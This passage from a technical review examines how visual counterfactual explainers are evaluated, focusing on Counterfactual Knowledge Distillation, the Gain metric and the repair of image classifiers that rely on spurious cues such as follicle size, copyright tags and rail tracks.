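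With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, adding scores to a prediction model could make it fit noise and predict worse, even if the scores contained useful information. The study could reliably detect only large effects (correlations of at least 0.5 within a dataset). It also measured what people thought of the explanations, not whether people could predict the classifier's answers.

These results may not hold for images, where a viewer can miss a change. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) cites user studies of attribution maps. In those studies, the maps were no more helpful than the nearest training examples for judging a model's decisions, and automated scores barely predicted how useful the maps were.

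An exploratory study in *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) let participants change a bird's attributes in a picture and see whether the classifier's prediction changed. Participants could therefore try changes that a single fixed counterfactual leaves out. Kelly and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether their altered medical images are useful to clinicians.

### Repairing the classifier

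Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) tests explanations by using them to fix a classifier. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* while studying a model that sorts rat ovarian follicles into two growth stages. Biologists distinguish the stages by the layers of cells around the egg. Heat maps didn't reveal what the model relied on. Counterfactuals for a second classifier, trained on the same follicles, changed the follicle's size.

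*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,507 follicle images in which size alone gives the right answer 82% of the time. A classifier could therefore learn to use size as a shortcut.

CFKD works as follows:

1. Take a labelled training image and make a counterfactual that the classifier puts in a different class.
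2. Ask a teacher, which can be a person or a program, whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the altered image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

If the defining feature did change, the 2023 version adds the image with its new label, while the 2026 version discards it.

The evaluator then measures accuracy on test images in which the spurious cue no longer predicts the class:

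Gain = 100 × (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100 − accuracy before)

Gain is the percentage of the classifier's errors that the repair removes. A Gain of 100 means no errors remain, and a negative Gain means the repair made the classifier worse.

CFKD and substitutability can give the same image opposite labels. Suppose explainer A changes a disc's background from blue to green, and the classifier's output changes to "square". Substitutability would label the new image "square". The teacher in CFKD would label it "disc", because the shape hasn't changed, which would teach the classifier to ignore the background. Explainer B would instead produce a square on a green background. The teacher would accept this as a real change of class, so the image wouldn't correct anything. B can therefore score higher than A on substitutability without helping to correct the classifier.

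### Gain across three papers

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* reports Gain for SCE and three other explainers, with a simulated expert as the teacher. Two later papers by overlapping teams repeat the comparison. The table shows Gain for ResNet-18 classifiers on Square and on the smiling faces with a copyright tag. The values in the October 2025 columns are converted from the accuracies that Bender and colleagues report.

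| Explainer | Square, June 2025 | Square, October 2025 | Square, October 2026 | Tagged faces, June 2025 | Tagged faces, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 93.4 | 89 | 90.6 | 69.6 | 58 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 0 | 38.8 | 37.8 | 58 |
| FastDiME | −3.3 | 76 | 66.3 | 8.3 | 19 |
| DiME | 9.3 | 0 | 69.1 | 3.0 | 22 |

SCE does best in every column, although ACE nearly matches it on the tagged faces in October 2025. The other methods' results vary widely. FastDiME made the Square classifier slightly worse in one paper and removed three quarters of the errors in the next. ACE's 38.8 is an average of four runs with a standard deviation of 38.8, as if half the runs had failed completely. The results evidently depend heavily on how the repair is set up, for example on how strong the planted cue is.

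Flip rate is a poor guide to Gain. In the June 2025 results for tagged faces, DiME flipped more than twice as many predictions as ACE but had a far lower Gain. But the four explainers ranked in the same order on Gain as on the non-adversarial rate, which measures how many flips carry over to a distilled copy.

That agreement didn't hold in the 2026 experiments. One task was to recognise blond hair, and nearly all the blond people in the training data were women. The explainer DAE had a non-adversarial rate of 95.4%, the second highest of six, but the lowest Gain, 5.0. DAE changes hair colour, makeup and gender together, much as explainer B changes shape and background together. Such changes carry over to other networks easily but don't isolate the cue that needs correcting.

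### Can a meaningless change produce a high Gain?

The 2026 paper introduces a faster explainer, DiDAE. It uses a foundation model, a large network trained on a wide range of images, to turn a picture into a list of numbers. A dictionary splits the list into separate features, such as hair colour. DiDAE moves one feature to the edge of its usual range, and a generator produces the resulting image. DiDAE needs no step-by-step search, so it makes about 48 images per second on Square, while SCE makes about one every 50 seconds.

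Bender and colleagues don't report FID or any measure of distance from the original. They argue that FID evaluates a set of images rather than a single explanation, and that distance measures give good scores to many small changes spread over the picture, which are uninformative to a viewer. They also point out that their own scores for fidelity, sparsity and diversity all depend on other networks, so a pattern that fools every network trained on the same data could score well on all three.

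They claim that only Gain is immune to this, because a classifier learns nothing from a meaningless change. Their blond-hair results fit the claim. SCE flipped the predictions of both the classifier and its distilled copy for 96.5% of the faces, but often by painting masks and textures on them. Its Gain was 23.4, compared with 35.5 for DiDAE.

The claim is too strong, however. Suppose an explainer adds a faint pattern to a disc, the classifier classifies the image as a square, and the teacher labels it "disc". Retraining on such images is a form of the robust training that Ilyas and colleagues proposed. If small changes can reverse the spurious cue, as with a faint texture left by one hospital's scanner, the retrained classifier may rely less on that cue. A change that means nothing to a viewer could then raise the Gain.

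The change doesn't have to be visible to the teacher either. In most of these experiments the teacher is an oracle, a model trained on data without the spurious cue. The procedure Bender and colleagues describe adds an altered image whenever the oracle's answer differs from the classifier's. An invisible change that causes only the classifier to err would meet that condition. The June 2025 paper calls this procedure a simulation of a human study, but the procedure can't show that a person would notice or understand anything.

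The Square results also cast some doubt on the claim. In the 2026 paper, DiME flipped the predictions of both the classifier and its copy for only 8% of the pictures, but its Gain was 69.1. The paper suggests that a few reasonable images may be enough to repair a classifier on simple data. If so, a high Gain doesn't show that most of an explainer's images are good.

### What else affects Gain

A model can improve somewhat without any explanations. Bender and colleagues added random variations of the training images, made with the same diffusion model that their explainer uses, and accuracy on the tagged faces rose from 51.3% to 63.1%. CFKD reached only 62.1% with DiME's counterfactuals and 60.6% with FastDiME's. A positive Gain therefore doesn't prove that the explanations helped. An evaluator should subtract the Gain that random variations produce, much as the corrected version of substitutability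 subtracts chance.

Gain depends on the teacher's knowledge as well as on the explanation. On Square, a human teacher, an oracle and a program that knew where the square was all improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced it to guessing. CFKD improved classifiers even when the researchers had planted no spurious cue. They suggest that it corrected for unknown ones, but the oracle may also have passed on knowledge from its better training data.

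For DiDAE on the blond-hair task, changing the teacher or the classifier made a large difference:

| Set-up | Gain |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, with an oracle judging each image | 32.7 |
| ResNet-18, with a person judging each kind of change once | 20.9 |
| A simple classifier built on the foundation model, with the oracle | 70.6 |

The first two rows differ by about as much as DiDAE's lead over SCE on this task, and the first and third differ by three times as much. Scores are therefore comparable only if every explainer has the same teacher and repairs the same classifier. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that Gain is coarse and depends on the teacher.

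Gain also requires the classifier to have a flaw to repair. If an eyeglasses classifier relies on glasses, a faithful explainer will draw glasses, the teacher will accept every image, and the Gain will be zero, which is the same score a useless explainer would get. The June 2025 paper therefore reports no Gain for its ordinary smile and blond-hair tasks.

The evaluator also usually has to know the flaw in advance to build test data without it. An oracle needs such data too. As Bender and colleagues pointed out in 2023, anyone who had that data should simply train the classifier on it. A human teacher avoids this problem but may have to judge thousands of images.

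Choosing when to stop the repair is also difficult, because ordinary validation images contain the same spurious cue as the training images. The 2023 paper proposes feedback accuracy, the share of new counterfactuals that the teacher accepts. On faces with a planted brightness shift, feedback accuracy rose along with accuracy on clean test images, while ordinary validation accuracy fell.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared CFKD with other ways of removing spurious cues when data are scarce. They found that CFKD was the most consistently effective, though one of the researchers is also its lead developer. They also found that validation sets had too few examples without the spurious cue for them to choose models and settings reliably.

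### Repairing a flaw that nobody planted

DiDAE can also search for unknown flaws. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars in ordinary ImageNet photographs. They ranked 6,144 dictionary features by how often changing each one flipped the classifier's answer. Features of the car's body came first, followed by rail tracks and graffiti. The tracks were a new finding, but other researchers had already reported graffiti as a spurious cue for freight cars, which is good independent support for the method.

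The paper's first author acted as the teacher and marked tracks as spurious. One round of CFKD raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2% over four groups (freight and passenger cars, each with and without tracks). The Gain was 21.6.

That is weak evidence of a repair. Before the attempted repair, the classifier misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting a single image in one of those groups would raise the average by 0.9 or 1.5 points, which is more than the total improvement. The altered pictures are also hard to interpret because the edits often changed the entire scene and sometimes left no train car. A changed prediction could be due to the missing car instead of the added tracks.

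A test with a planted cue gave a clearer result. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats, using only fireboats that were spraying water and lifeboats that weren't. DiDAE ranked the water jet first. After the repair, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one, as expected if the classifier had relied on the jet to recognise fireboats and now relied on it less.
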